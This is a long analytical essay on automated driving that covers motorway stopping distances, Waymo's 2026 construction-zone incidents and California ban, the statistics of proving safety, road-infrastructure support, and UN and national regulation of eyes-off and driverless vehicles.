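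For eyes-off driving, the obvious reply is to give drivers more warning. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) considers varying the warning time instead of fixing one figure for everybody. Longer warnings help with events that the car can foresee, but for a ladder in the road, every extra second is another 36 metres that the car must handle alone. A car that can manage any situation for 30 seconds and then stop somewhere safe hardly needs the driver for safety. Long enough warnings would therefore turn an eyes-off car into a driverless one, so I think people who give this reply accept much of what supporters of the third route argue.

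### The missing data

The dispute over supervised assistance would be easier to settle with mileage by driving mode and road type, and a count of all crashes, not only severe ones. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of this data. It requested monthly mileage since July 2024 for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving, and, for each poor-visibility crash, the type of road and the time between the last alert and the impact. Similar figures from every maker, compared with manual driving by the same owners on the same roads, would remove most of the distortions in the crashes-per-mile claims.

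A study would need roughly 1,400 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% fall in crashes from no change. That is about twenty times the number of lane-departure crashes the assisted Rogues had.

Existing records won't provide this evidence. According to WardsAuto, no US federal rule requires these systems to record vehicle data in a crash, and the NTSB wants one. Police reports are a poor substitute because, as IIHS found in August 2026, officers usually don't record that a driver was using a phone.

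For eyes-off cars, the useful figures would be the slowest takeover times on real motorways and the number of times a car had to stop because nobody responded. Mercedes and BMW may already have some of these figures in the data recorders that the UN regulation requires.

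## Are motorways the easier place to start?

Every plan that starts on motorways assumes that a car will seldom need human help there. This is a reasonable assumption because all the traffic on a carriageway moves in one direction, with a barrier between it and oncoming vehicles. The lanes are clearly marked, there are no junctions or traffic lights, and the law bans pedestrians and cyclists. A car doing 130 km/h closes on a lorry doing 80 km/h at only 50 km/h, whereas two cars approaching each other on a country road, each doing 90 km/h, close at 180 km/h. In a city, the software also has to predict whether a child will step off the kerb or a cyclist will swerve round a parked van.

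Human drivers find motorways easier too. American interstates have about a third as many crashes per mile as other roads. But what is easy for people may not be easy for computers, and an average crash rate is a poor guide to the rare moments when something goes wrong. At motorway speed, a car has less time to respond and fewer safe ways to stop.

### Stopping distance

A car covers some distance before its brakes act and more while it slows down. At a speed *v*, in metres per second, with a reaction time *t* and a braking rate *a*, the total is

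$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes a reaction time of one second for the system to detect the object, decide that it is a real obstacle and apply the brakes. Braking at 5 m/s² is hard braking on a dry road, and 3 m/s² is about what a slippery road might allow.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 15 m | 20 m |
| 60 km/h | 44 m | 63 m |
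| 95 km/h | 96 m | 142 m |
| 130 km/h | 166 m | 253 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 130 km/h needs nearly four times as much road to stop as one at 60 km/h. Faster electronics that halve the reaction time at 130 km/h save only 18 m, and the car still needs almost 150 m to stop.

### What the sensors have to see

At 130 km/h on a dry road, the car has to recognise a ladder at least 166 m away to stop in time. A ladder lying flat is perhaps 15 cm high. A lidar whose beams are a tenth of a degree apart vertically has 29 cm between neighbouring beams at 166 m, so they may all miss the ladder. At 44 m, the stopping distance from 60 km/h, the beams are about 8 cm apart and at least one should hit it.

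Other sensors also have weaknesses at this range. Radar measures speed well, but it has trouble telling a stationary object in the lane from a sign or bridge above it. Cameras need light, and dipped headlights reach much less than 166 m. The car can't brake for every faint signal, because a needless emergency stop at 130 km/h could cause a crash.

Sometimes an obstacle is hidden until it is too late to stop. Suppose an automated car follows a van at 130 km/h with a two-second gap, which is 72 m. The van swerves and reveals a broken-down car in the lane. The automated car travels 36 m during its one-second reaction time, brakes at 5 m/s² over the remaining 36 m, and hits the stationary car at about 110 km/h. To avoid the collision, it would have to change lanes, which is safe only if the next lane is open and empty. A longer following gap would also help, but other drivers tend to fill it.

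### Why stopping in the lane is a poor fallback

A robotaxi that stops on a side street usually causes a queue at worst. On a motorway, it poses the same danger as the broken-down vehicle in the example above. If the lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, one arrives every 2.4 seconds, and 250 drivers have to avoid the stopped car in ten minutes. A car that hits it at 130 km/h carries almost 19 times the energy it would have at 30 km/h. In both fatal crashes of hands-free Fords in 2024, the Ford hit a stationary car.

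On a motorway, a car without a human backup has to keep driving after a fault until it reaches a hard shoulder or an exit, and roadworks often remove the shoulder.

In a May 2026 recall, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Stopping on a fast road and driving into deep water are both dangerous, and the software has to choose between them before the car reaches the water.

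### Waymo's year on the motorway

Waymo was the first robotaxi company to carry passengers on motorways without a driver, starting in three areas in November 2025 and later adding Miami and Austin, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Within a year of the launch, its cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction.

| Date (2026) | Place | Cars | What happened |
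|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past a sign closing the slip road, into planned roadworks |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | US Route 101, near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active construction closure |

Waymo described the first 13 entries in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After the Phoenix entries, the company's safety committee restricted motorway driving until staff had improved how they tracked closures. The May entries had a different cause. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, so the car moved between the cones.

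In a post quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), one passenger described feeling "utterly helpless" as the car went through cones, swerved around lorries and drove away from the police. None of the spring entries involved injuries or collisions.

Waymo restricted motorway driving again on 19 May. In June it recalled all 3,871 of its automated driving systems that could drive on motorways without a human. By 29 June every driverless car had new software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure.

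Waymo began to resume motorway driving on 25 June, according to the filing. Passengers seem to have waited longer, since Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann expected cars back on Bay Area motorways within days.

Three cars entered the closure on Route 101 a little over three months later. The next day, 6 November, another Waymo encountered a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

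On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's motorways. The department judged the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The order became public on 17 November. The department wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for doing so.

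Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It still suspended motorway rides in its other markets too, but continued city rides and kept testing on motorways with trained specialists on board. Walford notes that trips take longer and cost passengers more without motorways.

Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed motorway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. In late November, Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed lanes and its cars remained off motorways, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Hale counts 11 entries behind the closed-lane recall, presumably after the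 first recall, which had listed 13.

#### What makes roadworks hard

Roadworks remove most of the features that make motorways easy. Cones mark lanes that differ from the painted ones, the car's map is out of date, the shoulder may be gone and people are on foot next to fast traffic. Sometimes traffic runs in both directions on one carriageway. A system designed around the regularity of motorways faces its hardest conditions there, at a speed that leaves little time to respond. Digital warnings of roadworks might help, if road authorities supplied them reliably.

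The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven in May and three in November. Cars in a fleet run similar software, so they may all make the same mistake at the same place until somebody intervenes, whereas a human who misreads a closure usually does so alone. The company can also correct the whole fleet at once, but when Waymo tried this in June, the mistake came back.

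Waymo's record is limited evidence that motorways are harder than city streets. Human drivers stray into closed lanes too, nobody was hurt, and the recall filing gives no motorway mileage from which to calculate a rate. Waymo had also developed its cars in cities, and a developer that began on motorways might have practised more on closures. Even so, a company with years of driverless experience could not get its cars to follow a simple rule, to stay out of coned-off lanes, for a full year. The lesson applies less to eyes-off cars, which can prompt the driver to take over at roadworks, but only if they recognise the roadworks, which several of the Waymos failed to do.

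### How many lives are at stake

Motorways carry a lot of traffic but account for a small share of deaths. In the European Union, about 9% of the roughly 20,400 road deaths in 2023 were on motorways, according to the European Commission. Rural roads accounted for 52% and urban ones for 38%. In the United States, roughly one in eight of the about 43,000 road deaths in 2021 was on an interstate.

Motorways also have fewer deaths per kilometre driven. American interstates had about 4 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in 2021, compared with about 10 on all other roads. Not every EU country publishes distances by type of road, but Germany does. In 2019 its motorways carried about a third of the traffic and had 356 of the country's 3,046 road deaths, which is about 1.4 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, against roughly 5 on other German roads. Crashes are rarer on motorways, but each one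 is more likely to kill. American interstates have an eighth of the country's road deaths but only a tenth of its crashes, so a crash there is nearly 30% deadlier than one elsewhere.

These shares set a ceiling on what motorway automation can save. If *D* is the number of road deaths, *m* the motorways' share of them, *s* the share of motorway driving that is automated and *e* the proportion of deaths the system prevents, then the number of lives saved is roughly

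$$D \times m \times s \times e$$

A perfect motorway driving system in every vehicle would save about 1,800 lives a year in the EU and about 5,400 in the United States. If cars drove themselves for a fifth of all motorway distance and prevented 80% of the deaths that would otherwise occur over that distance, they would save about 290 lives a year in the EU, or 1.4% of its road deaths.

The ceiling is approximate, because an automated car might avoid a crash that another driver would have caused, and restful motorway journeys might draw traffic away from rural roads. At German death rates, each billion kilometres driven on motorways instead of rural roads would save about four lives. But people might also drive farther because the journey is easier, which would add deaths.

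Saving lives is a weak argument for starting on motorways, because the largest share of European road deaths is on rural roads, which have oncoming traffic and often no barrier. A plan that begins on motorways reaches those roads late. Robotaxis begin in cities, which have many more pedestrians than motorways and four times as many road deaths in the EU. The stronger argument for motorways is that drivers spend many hours on them and would like to do something else.

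### Proving that a safe road has become safer

Low death rates also make it hard to show that an automated car is at least as safe as a human. If a car has a true rate of *r* deaths per kilometre, the chance that it drives *n* kilometres without any is

$$e^{-rn}$$

(here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* kilometres without a death, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below

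$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The safer the human drivers on a road, the farther the car must go to match them.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per billion km | Distance needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| All American roads, 2021 | 8.5 | 350 million km |
| American interstates, 2021 | 4 | 750 million km |
| German motorways, 2019 | 1.4 | 2.1 billion km |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation for all American roads in 2016 and got 275 million miles (440 million km), because the death rate was lower then. At its current 6 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need to drive on interstates for about a year and a half without a death to show that it matches human drivers there, and on German motorways for more than four years. A single death would raise the distance needed on interstates from 750 million km to nearly 1.2 billion,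 even if the car were safer than people.

If GM's test cars had driven their five million miles unsupervised and without a death, that would show only that their death rate was below about 370 per billion kilometres, a limit roughly 90 times the rate on American interstates.

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so developers can learn from them faster. This is how Waymo could estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes. But crashes of all kinds are rarer on motorways, so collecting the same evidence there takes about three times as many miles as on other American roads. A low rate of minor crashes also doesn't guarantee a low rate of deadly ones at 130 km/h.

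The rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that failures are independent, but neither is true of a fleet. Each software update makes earlier miles weaker evidence about the cars now on the road. If seven cars enter closed lanes on the same day, the failures probably share a cause and are closer to one failure than to seven. A billion kilometres in good weather on familiar routes may include very few unusual closures.

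Counting the difficult situations themselves can be more useful. A car that meets 1,000 lane closures and stays out of every closed lane probably has a failure rate below 3 in 1,000. That rate would still be too high for a fleet that meets thousands of closures a year, but a large fleet could meet 1,000 closures quickly, and a test track could reproduce the strangest ones. A regulator could ask for this evidence before the cars carried passengers, whereas evidence on deaths would arrive only years later.

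## Do automated vehicles need changed roads?

When an automated car drives into a closed lane, its developer can improve the software, or the road authority can mark closures more clearly and send warnings to cars. Governments and engineers disagree about how much developers and road authorities should each do.

The US Department of Transportation expects automated vehicles to drive safely on today's roads without radio links or special roadside equipment. It does not expect road owners to invest specially in them in the foreseeable future. Fischer (2026) summarises this national strategy, published in September, in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. The strategy is non-binding guidance, but it fits the way companies sell cars. A car sold across the country will encounter faded lines and missing signs somewhere, and interstates are only about 1% of American public roads by length.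 A car that can handle these conditions needs little help on better roads.

Many European motorway operators want roads to give automated vehicles more support. A car's sensors cannot see round a bend or through a lorry, but the operator often has cameras along the road and knows where its crews are working. *Road Infrastructure Support Levels for Automated Driving (ISAD)* (Erhart, 2021), produced for the Austrian operator ASFINAG, presents roadside support as a way to fill temporary gaps in a vehicle's operating limits, such as those caused by roadworks or bad weather. With this support, an eyes-off car might continue through roadworks instead of handing control back to its driver.

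The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the American strategy also includes sharing live data on emergency closures and shifted lanes along interstates. They differ mainly over roadside hardware, which costs far more than sharing data.

### Lines, signs and the 2023 American manual

Road markings and signs are the cheapest road features to change. The Federal Highway Administration addressed both in December 2023, in the 11th edition of its *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national rulebook for signs, signals and markings. According to the Maryland Department of Transportation (2024), the manual's new Part 5 was the first American regulatory standard to guide road agencies in preparing for automated vehicles.

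Part 5 starts from the observation that driving automation handles inconsistency poorly. The Texas edition, TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), contains the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Problem for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Lane and edge lines at least 6 inches (15 cm) wide | Cameras lose thin or worn lines sooner |
| A dotted edge line across the mouth of each slip road | A car tracking the edge line may follow it off the motorway |
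| Chevrons in the wedge between the motorway and an exit | The wedge can look like a lane |
| Prompt removal of old lines at roadworks | The car may follow the wrong set |
| Consistent refresh rates on electronic signs | The lights flicker too fast for the eye, but a camera can catch them dark |
| Signs placed so that they clearly belong to one road or lane | The car may obey the speed limit of a parallel road |

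A 6-inch line takes half as much paint again as a 4-inch one. Agencies repaint regularly anyway, so they can make the change then.

Nearly all of Part 5 is voluntary. Its one firm rule is that any machine-readable code on a sign must be invisible to the human eye. It does not cover digital infrastructure, road geometry, pavement condition or maintenance levels. Most of its recommendations should help human drivers too. ITS America, a transport-technology association, had argued for the same principle in its *Automated Vehicle Standing Advisory Committee Cross Industry Report* (2021). Since companies design automated vehicles for existing roads, the association wanted public money to go first to projects that benefit both automated vehicles and human drivers.

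States had until 18 January 2026 to adopt the new edition or bring their own manuals into line with it, according to FHWA's *MUTCDs & Traffic Control Devices Information by State*. *State MUTCD Adoption*, a list kept by the engineering consultancy Kittelson, shows what each state intended as of June. Twenty-two were using the national manual, one of them with an added sign supplement, 18 were adding a state supplement, and 10 were publishing their own version. Texas and California are among those 10, and both kept the part on automated vehicles. California's version of that part is Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026).

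A state can adopt Part 5 without repainting any lines. Still, almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Traffic Control Devices Manual*, a November 2026 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, considered the manual authoritative. Many were reluctant to depart from its requirements for fear of lawsuits after a crash. That fear gives them no reason to follow voluntary advice, but it keeps signs and markings similar from state to state, which helps any system that has to recognise them.

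### Maps, closure notices and places to stop

A detailed map gives the car information about lanes, exits and speed limits before its sensors can see them. GM, Waymo and Aurora make their own maps, so they mainly need road authorities to report changes promptly. In February 2026 the Department of Transportation asked the public and industry for advice on a national strategy for such data (Federal Register, 2026). *Enabling and Advancing Possibilities* (National Academies, 2026) warns that collecting and digitising it can still be expensive.

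Roadworks change fastest, and the US Department of Transportation has sponsored a common format for reporting them, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Agencies use it to publish where a closure starts and ends, when it applies and which lanes it affects. These notices might have kept Waymo's cars out of the planned closures in Phoenix. They would have helped less in the Bay Area, where the software may have prioritized another hazard over the cones.

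A notice is also only as accurate as the crew's last update. If workers start early or move the cones, the car meets a closure that its data does not show, so it has to recognise cones anyway. The notice helps by giving the car more time. AustriaTech, an Austrian mobility agency, gives the example of a message telling a car to use lane 2 because of a construction site on lane 1 in 500 metres. At 130 km/h that is about 14 seconds' warning, enough for a lane change. But 500 m is slightly less than the 525 m that an eyes-off car needs if its driver ignores a takeover request and it has to stop, so at that speed the message should go out earlier.

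Places to stop matter most to driverless vehicles, and spending in England gives an idea of their cost. In 2022 the British government allocated £390 million for more than 150 extra emergency areas on motorways without a permanent hard shoulder, or up to £2.6 million each. With one every mile, that is about £1.6 million per kilometre in each direction. The programme was intended for human drivers whose cars break down, and they benefit just as much.

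### Roadside sensors, radio and the ISAD levels

A camera on a pole can detect hazards hidden from a car, such as a broken-down vehicle behind a van. Each pole on Michigan's I-94 pilot holds sensors, a computer and communications equipment, and the software detects stalled vehicles, animals and pooling water, according to Axios. Cavnue began with cameras and may add radar. At the pilot's 200 m spacing, the full 63 km corridor would need about 315 pole locations.

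The pole can send the warning directly to the car by short-range radio within a fraction of a second, but many cars have no receiver. The mobile phone network reaches more cars and needs no new roadside transmitters, but its delays are less predictable.

The EU-funded project INFRAMIX developed Infrastructure Support Levels for Automated Driving (ISAD), which rate how much support a stretch of road gives automated vehicles. The levels run from E, an ordinary road, to A, the fullest support.

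| Level | What the road provides | What the vehicle must still do |
|---|---|---|
| E | Physical signs and markings only | Read everything with its own sensors |
| D | A digital map that includes fixed signs | Detect roadworks and changing signs |
| C | Changing information in digital form, such as variable speed limits, closures and weather warnings | Detect surrounding traffic |
| B | Live data on individual vehicles from roadside sensors | Plan its own manoeuvres |
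| A | Advice on speed, gap or lane | Judge whether the advice is safe and carry it out |

AustriaTech's lane message is an example of level A. Each stretch of road has its own level, so one motorway can have several. According to slides from ARCADE (2019), operators wanted the scale partly so that they and carmakers would mean the same thing by a supportive road. ASFINAG rates its network automatically in its own database and could in future raise or lower a stretch's level as conditions change, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving*. For example, a stretch might drop from B to C if its roadside sensors failed.

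ISAD describes the information a road provides and does not cover the physical road, so a level A stretch could still have sharp bends, worn lane markings or nowhere to stop. Researchers have since proposed a second scale, to be used alongside ISAD, that rates how well a road segment's geometry and usual weather suit automation.

### New lanes, and a narrow one in San Diego

New lanes cost the most. On the M4 west of London, the British government spent £848 million turning the hard shoulder into a traffic lane over 51 km, with new signs, cameras and bridges. That came to nearly £17 million per kilometre for both directions, without building a new road. Japan's Autoflow Road would cost much more. In 2024, the Japanese press reported an estimate of up to ¥3.7 trillion for the roughly 500 km from Tokyo to Osaka, or about ¥7 billion per kilometre.

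Prices like these make it attractive to fit another lane into the existing width. *Safety Impact Evaluation of a Narrow Automated Vehicle-Exclusive Reversible Lane* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Jahangiri and colleagues, 2021) examines such a plan for Interstate 15 near San Diego, where eight Buicks drove themselves in 1997. The motorway has four express lanes between two fixed barriers, and a movable barrier divides them between the two directions. California's transport department saw room for a fifth lane, but it would be only 9 feet (2.7 m) wide instead of the usual 12 feet (3.7 m). The plan was to reserve this lane for automated cars, which might hold a straighter line than human drivers, and to reverse its direction with the rush hour.

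To find out whether cars could keep to such a lane, the researchers first reviewed the lane-keeping systems of 15 manufacturers up to mid-2019. Few of the manufacturers published any accuracy figures. Developers had built and tested their systems for 12-foot lanes, and one Hyundai system worked only in lanes 10 to 15 feet wide. Of 186 relevant complaints from owners of cars built between 2014 and 2019, 37% described a car swerving towards another lane. About 70% of the 17 experts who answered a questionnaire liked the idea of an automated lane on this road. The others worried about cars merging in and out, and several experts pointed out that 9 feet leaves little room to avoid an obstacle.

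The team then simulated 7 miles (11 km) of the express lanes in the morning peak, using traffic counts from October 2019. They assumed that 15%, 30% or 45% of the cars were eyes-off and compared the results with the existing traffic.

| Measure | Eyes-off cars in the ordinary express lanes | Eyes-off cars in a reserved 9-foot lane |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | No measurable change | Up to 14% higher |
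| Vehicles per mile of lane | No significant change | Up to 24% higher |
| Average speed | No measurable change | 2–8 mph lower |
| Speed difference between the left lane and the next | 0.2–2.2 mph | 1.9–14.3 mph |

Speeds fell because the researchers assumed that cars in the reserved lane would obey the speed limit, which only about 30% of the other drivers did.

These results are weak evidence that the lane would add capacity. Southbound traffic was already moving at over 70 mph, with roughly 800 to 1,200 vehicles an hour in each of three lanes, so the road had spare capacity. The model also represents how cars follow one another, and it can't show whether a real car would stay inside a 9-foot lane. The width saved would have given a second lane to the northbound side, which carried about 800 vehicles an hour, while the busier southbound side kept three.

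Narrow lanes save less space than they seem to. A car 1.85 m wide has about 90 cm on each side in a 12-foot lane and 45 cm in a 9-foot one. An American lorry can be 2.6 m wide, which would leave about 7 cm on each side, so a 9-foot lane would exclude lorries, the vehicles that already drive themselves on motorways. Narrowing one lane frees only 3 feet. An ordinary motorway with three lanes on each side would have to narrow all three on one side to fit a fourth, and could do so only when nearly every vehicle was automated. Interstate 15 was a special case because it had a spare strip.

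Some of the saved width would also be used up, because the researchers recommend widening the lane on bends and putting a physical barrier between it and the next lane to stop swerving cars. In the San Diego layout, which remained a proposal, the barrier would cut the lane off from the 8-foot shoulder on the far side of two ordinary lanes. Automated cars also tend to follow exactly the same track, which wears ruts into the surface where water can collect. Programming them to wander slightly would spread the wear, but a 9-foot lane leaves little room for that.

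### Who goes first, and who replaces the equipment

Carmakers can't design a car that depends on roadside data until most motorways reliably provide it, and road authorities have little reason to install equipment that hardly any car can use. The American programme of the 1990s had the same problem with its magnets. The problem is hard to solve because carmakers have to make their cars safe on unequipped roads anyway, and the equipment then adds less.

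One option is to invest in road changes that are useful before any automated car uses them. Wider lane markings and emergency areas qualify, and roadside cameras may too. The cameras in Michigan's pilot sent detections to the state's road managers from the start, and detecting a stalled car sooner helps everyone behind it.

Supporters of roadside equipment also argue that traffic improves for everyone even if only a few vehicles follow its guidance. INFRAMIX simulations showed that roadside support could cut delays at bottlenecks by more than 14%, even when connected and automated vehicles were rare, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Cavnue, citing a European study, told Axios that traffic jams shorten for all drivers if one car in a hundred follows the guidance. Both figures need to be confirmed on a real road, because simulated drivers follow advice more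 reliably than real ones and Cavnue sells the equipment.

The other problem is that engineers commonly design pavement to last 20 years or more, whereas a camera, computer or radio may be out of date in ten. Roadside equipment has already become outdated this way in the United States. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission reserved a band for short-range radio links between vehicles and roads, and states later installed roadside units for a standard related to Wi-Fi. Few cars ever used it. In 2020 the commission gave more than half the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and chose a rival standard based on mobile phone technology for the rest. Rules from 2024 gave owners of the older equipment two years to stop using it, although many of the units still worked.

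Michigan plans to make a private company, Cavnue, responsible for keeping the technology up to date. Cavnue will update its software and hardware to match its carmaker partners' standards, according to *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project*, a question-and-answer page from the state's transport department (MDOT). This moves the risk of buying the wrong technology away from taxpayers and gives the job to a firm with a reason to stay compatible with new cars. But the planned contract would last 50 years, so if the equipment on the poles lasted ten, Cavnue would have to replace it four times. If the user fees it hopes for never came, the state could be left with a lane of ageing electronics or a bill for replacing them.

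## Which laws must change, and who is liable?

The law must change in three ways before a commuter can watch a film while the car drives along a motorway. Most countries wrote their traffic laws on the assumption that somebody is always watching the road, so those laws must now let the driver look away. The authorities must allow the system to be sold. The law must also set out who pays for the damage if the car crashes and who, if anyone, is fined.

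Supervised assistance needs little more than technical approval, because the person at the wheel is still legally the driver. A driverless taxi needs all three changes, and some older vehicle rules, such as those written on the assumption that every vehicle has a steering wheel, make no sense for it. Carmakers therefore have a legal reason to start with driver assistance.

### Three UN regulations

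In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, a procedure known as type approval. Much of the checking follows UN regulations made under a 1958 agreement, and countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals under it. The United States, Canada and China are outside this agreement. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in later if it finds a defect.

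Regulation 157, on eyes-off lane keeping, dates from 24 June 2020 and took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers one function on one type of road, at first up to 60 km/h. Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h and adding lane changes in September 2020, before the original text was in force, so lawmakers who started work that year had to write rules while the regulation was already being revised. Session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that the Swiss expert objected because Switzerland was revising its traffic rules around the version just adopted. Most of the other countries that spoke were fairly supportive, and both changes took effect in January 2023.

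Regulation 171, on supervised driver assistance, took effect in September 2024. Its introduction acknowledges Bainbridge's point that people supervise a system less carefully as it improves, to the point that some may mistake it for a self-driving one. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver and discourages carmakers from advertising with terms that national authorities consider misleading.

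The rules for supervised assistance have since loosened. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed changes that let the car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without asking the driver. Drivers may keep their hands off the wheel for this only on motorways, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels campaign group. Norway's representative worried that the changes brought assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group did not answer that question, replying instead that each round added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

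A country can also approve a system before its neighbours do. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after testing it for more than a year and a half, but the approval is valid only in the Netherlands until EU member states vote to extend it. Germany's transport minister supported a quick extension in October, and Tesla offered to change the software's name (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The EU meeting expected to consider the extension moved to 15 December (Reuters, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*).

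### The general regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, six years after Regulation 157, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems of every kind, eyes-off or driverless, on motorways or in cities. The rules take two legal forms. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, so approvals under it will count in other countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical content but belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains.

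Both texts require the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer has to write a safety case to show that it does, as Aurora already does for its lorries. The rules set no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). To support a claim that the car stays out of lanes closed for roadworks, for example, the manufacturer would break it into smaller claims: the car recognises cones by day and by night, it gives them priority over less serious hazards, and it slows down when it is unsure. Each needs evidence from simulation, a test track or public roads. An assessor can then look for the claim with the weakest support. The Waymos that drove into closed lanes in May 2026 might have passed a test of cone recognition alone, if their fault lay in how the software weighed the cones against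 another hazard.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system for the company as well as a safety case for the vehicle. It has to show how it finds hazards, who decides that software is ready and what happens when an update changes the car's behaviour. Auditors check that these processes exist and that staff follow them. These checks matter because the car will probably be running different software next year from the version the authority approved.

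After the sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles, reporting the most serious events promptly and broader trends at intervals, and each vehicle must store data that investigators can use. Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it is adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the parties to the treaty object within six months. No manufacturer can hold an approval under the regulation until it is in force. The global version went into the UN registry on the day of the vote, but each signatory still has to write it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides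 it cannot do so only has to explain why in writing.

### Approval does not open the road

Type approval allows a car to have an eyes-off system, but Regulation 157 leaves it to national traffic law whether the person in the driving seat may watch a film while the system is driving.

International traffic law also leaves the rules on using automated driving to each country. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats an automated system as meeting that requirement if it complies with the technical rules and with the law of the country where it is driving. A motorist who may watch a film in an approved car in one country could therefore have to stop watching after crossing a border in the same car on the same motorway.

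| Country | Eyes-off driving in private cars | Driverless vehicles | Who normally compensates the victim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Legal since 2017 | Legal since 2021 in approved areas | The keeper's insurer |
| United Kingdom | Awaiting full implementation of a 2024 Act | Pilots first, full scheme planned for late 2027 | The vehicle's insurer |
| Japan | Legal since 2020 | Legal since 2023 with a permit | The keeper's insurer |
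| China | Approved models on named roads | Local permits | Depends on local rules |
| United States | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on state law |

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act first. Since 2017 a driver may turn away from the traffic while an approved system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals or when the need is obvious. A 2021 law added driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities approve. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but who does not have to watch it constantly. German drivers have been allowed to look away for nine years, yet the two carmakers that offered such systems have withdrawn them, so in Germany at least, the law was not what held back eyes-off driving.

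The United Kingdom has written the most complete scheme. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving and names a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving but must still respond to a takeover request. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving. The scheme needs a lot of secondary legislation. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully implemented in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026.

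Japan legalised eyes-off driving in April 2020, before Honda launched its Legend with the feature. Since April 2023 an operator with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission can run driverless vehicles if it appoints a supervisor, who may work remotely. A haulier can apply for a permit for one route, so the law is well suited to the lorry trials on the Shin-Tomei.

China has approved eyes-off driving model by model, and its December 2025 approvals covered two models on listed roads. Cities have also made their own rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation holds the driver responsible if there is one and otherwise the vehicle's owner or manager, who can then claim against the manufacturer. A mandatory national standard that applies from July 2027 should make technical requirements more uniform. China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the global draft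 and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

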